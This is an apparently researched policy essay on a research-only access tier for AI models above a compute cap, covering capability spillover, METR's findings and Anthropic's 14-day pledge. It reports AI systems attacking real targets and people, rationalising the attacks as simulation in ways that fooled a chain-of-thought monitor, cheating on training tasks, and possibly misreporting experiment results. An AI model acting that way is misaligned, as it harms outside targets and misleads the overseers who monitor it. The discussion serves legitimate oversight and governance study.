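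A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought can be misled by it, as Anthropic found when it re-examined the Mythos 5 case. In July the company had said that its models attacked real targets because they thought they were in a simulation, as their chains of thought claimed. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence in front of it. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what the model did until that evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that its reasoning was biased towards whatever let it carry on with the task. A monitor they tested that reads chains of thought after the event would have missed the case, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that nothing real was at stake. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. A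 host should therefore judge a run by what the model does on the network as well as by what it writes.

### Safety research that makes models stronger

Capability spillover is hard to measure, but at least one case is large and well known. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method, now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, for teaching a system goals that are difficult to write down. People compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns which kind they prefer, and the system is trained to score well with the reward model. In 2022 OpenAI applied this to GPT-3 and found that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion weights to those from the original with 175 billion. ChatGPT came out of the same line of work later that year. The method probably did more to bring out what the models had already learned than to teach them anything new.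 It still turned research models into a product, and the money that followed paid for much larger models.

Repairing flawed training tasks may be a current example of how research could add risk. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as rewarding models that cheat. A model that can't cheat probably learns to do the work instead, so the repair should make it more capable as well as better behaved. Anyone training a model just under the cap would want to use the same method.

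Some safety work adds nothing to a model's abilities. In a test by OpenAI, product software and instructions cut attacks more than 100-fold without changing the model's weights. A monitor that ends a run when an agent leaves its test environment also leaves the weights unchanged, as does a probe that detects when a model represents a statement as false. Research into how models fail usually falls between work that adds abilities and work that doesn't, because a developer can use the same diagnosis to make a model safer or just more reliable.

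In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues measured how closely safety scores track general ability. The title is their word for presenting ordinary gains in ability as gains in safety. They combined each of dozens of language models' results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single ability score, then compared it with the model's results on safety tests. Many safety scores, including those on a popular test of truthfulness, rose closely with ability. Scores on tests of bias were much less closely related to it. More capable models got worse safety scores on tests of knowledge that could help someone build weapons.

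The study shows that developers would have improved many safety scores simply by training stronger models. It doesn't show that safety research made those models stronger, because a correlation across models can't isolate the effect of any one project. The finding is useful for deciding which projects to approve for a research-only tier. If a team proposes to raise a score that rises with ability anyway, success would be weak evidence of better safety and might mean that the team had found a way to make models more capable.

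Anthropic's 2026 results suggest that harmful conduct doesn't simply rise or fall with capability. Mythos 5 was the most prone of the tested models to attack outsiders, and its successors were less so. An internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5 stopped its attack once it identified its surroundings as real, but that may have been luck, since it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic thinks that adding more alignment exercises to training explains some of the improvement, and it tested this on problems it had held back from training. These are one company's tests of its own models, but they are a better target for research than a score that improves automatically with model size.

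The danger depends on how quickly algorithms improve without the tier. At the pace estimated earlier, a developer training at the cap would need about 4.2 years to match a model at 100 times the cap. If discoveries made in the tier sped up that progress by a tenth, the wait would shorten by about four and a half months, to 3.8 years. That may be acceptable in exchange for several years of safety research. A single breakthrough is a bigger worry. One on the scale of the transformer, with its reported 7.2-fold saving in compute, would be worth about 1.8 years of progress at the same pace. Most projects would produce no such breakthrough, but the panel can't tell beforehand which one might, so it would have to examine results before publication as well as plans.

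### Studying a model and putting it to work

The same login could let a team both study a model and use it as an assistant. Unless the rules separate these permissions, a team approved for an interpretability project would also get a very capable coding assistant.

The argument for allowing both is that the strongest models appear to speed up research a great deal. During its 11 weeks of work on Anthropic, METR found that the company's employees were getting much of their help from unreleased models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, describes informal polls and interviews in which people using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. If only the people making AI more capable have such help, safety researchers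 will fall further behind. A cap is also meant to gain time, and supporters of automated research would say that the same number of safety researchers could get much more done in that time with AI.

There is some evidence that a model can do useful alignment research. Anthropic has reported an experiment in which Claude devised methods to reduce alignment failures, and the company rejected any method that damaged certain other abilities. The company found the results encouraging, but it listed serious limits:

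- The failures were narrower than those in real products, and some failures are so rare or so new that no test for them exists.
- The checks covered only a few abilities chosen beforehand, so an accepted method may have damaged others.
- Automated audits only approximate how a model behaves in the real world.
- Nobody checked whether the improvements would survive a long period of further training on other tasks.

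The ability tests also checked only for damage. A research-only tier would need to check for gains too, because a repair that made the model much better at unrelated work would be a capability discovery.

Independent assessments are more cautious about how much models can do on their own. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before, well short of 12. The two figures measure different things, since the 12 is a person's impression of their own work and the 1.9 comes from the models' benchmark scores. But the gap suggests that faster individual work only partly translates into faster progress. METR also found that people were still in control and used the models mostly as assistants, although it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*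 adds that the measured gains were in "well specified tasks", and that METR's team had some internal disagreements about the findings. Alignment's hardest questions are poorly specified, so the same models may well help capability research more than safety research.

There is also reason for doubt because the AI investigators in *AuditBench* and in METR's work at OpenAI overlooked clues or showed worse judgement than people.

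Scher and colleagues regard automating alignment research as a gamble, partly because people might have no good reason to trust the answers. The Mythos 5 case makes that doubt more concrete. A model that interprets evidence in whatever way lets it finish its task might do the same with its own experiments and report that a repair had worked when it hadn't. If researchers believed the report, they might lift a cap because of a false result. People misread their own results too, but a model can produce hundreds of plausible papers in the time a reviewer takes to read one.

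Using a model above the cap as a research assistant is much less risky when someone can check its work. Researchers can check a program that records activations faster by comparing its numbers with the old program's, but they have no such simple test for a claim that a model has no hidden goals. The panel could therefore allow the model to help with easily checked tasks that a model below the cap has failed at, while still refusing to accept its judgment on whether something is safe.

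Refusing to let safety researchers use over-cap models as assistants would slow their work, and how much that matters depends on whether the cap holds. If every country enforced it and kept over-cap models out of capability work, safety researchers would not have to keep up with rapid capability gains and could manage with weaker assistants. The delay would matter a great deal if some laboratory were secretly using its best model to design a successor.

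METR's findings also count in favour of a research-only tier. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI, so existing models, if people can use them freely, could help developers build better models under the cap, and the cap would lose its effect sooner. A rule that lets people study the models but not use them for other work would remove some of that help, while allowing ordinary use or only capping training would not.

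### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Anthropic has begun to separate permissions by purpose. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed laws that would include a speed limit on AI systems improving themselves, along with voluntary steps that Anthropic would take first. Häggström (2026) quotes the company's pledge in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For the first 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. The pledge covers only capability research, so safety researchers could use the model from the first day, although news reports have described the pledge as a wait before using new models for research.

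Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait. Anthropic had also postponed the main training run of its next model from November to January at the earliest.

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks the pledge is almost worthless. He supposes that Claude might go through six more generations between the start of rapid self-improvement and a dangerous level of ability. Six 14-day waits would then add only 84 days. He is right that this would do little to slow a race, and Anthropic can end the experiment at any time. The pledge is more useful as a test of whether a company can separate safety research from capability research in its daily work. If its staff can't reliably do that for two weeks,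 an outside panel will have trouble doing it for years. Anthropic hasn't yet had time to publish results.

The tier would need a permanent version. An over-cap model is already trained, so a waiting period would soon end, and the model could then be used to help design its successors.

### What a limit on compute per project could settle

A limit on each project's token use would control how much work a model does. ITPro put token use at OpenAI at about $600 per researcher per day. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, that buys 60 million tokens, so one researcher working at that rate would use up a project's ceiling of 180 million in three days. Such a ceiling would stop a team from using the model as heavily as the companies do and from running large groups of agents around the clock.

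The ceiling should be set in tokens, because running a model takes far less compute than training one. A common rule of thumb is two operations per weight per token, a third of the figure for training. For a model with a trillion weights, 180 million tokens would take about 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP. That is less than a two-thousandth of the draft treaty's cap, so an inspector who looked only for large amounts of compute would miss it.

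A separate limit on training would also restrict spillover. With 10^21 FLOP per project, a researcher could test a new training method only on a small scale. Developers elsewhere would then have to find out whether it worked on a large model, which would take time and compute. Much would still spill over, since a finding that Scher cites suggests that about half of the innovations in two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s.

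A limit on usage can't reveal what the work is for. One team could use 50,000 tokens asking the model for a cheaper way to train other models, which would be more dangerous than another team using 150 million to measure how often the model sabotages its user. Someone would have to read a sample of the prompts to tell the two apart, and even that might fail if a skilled researcher wanted to hide the purpose. A limit on compute doesn't make a test safe either, since it took only one of the 122 British runs for an agent to target a real person.
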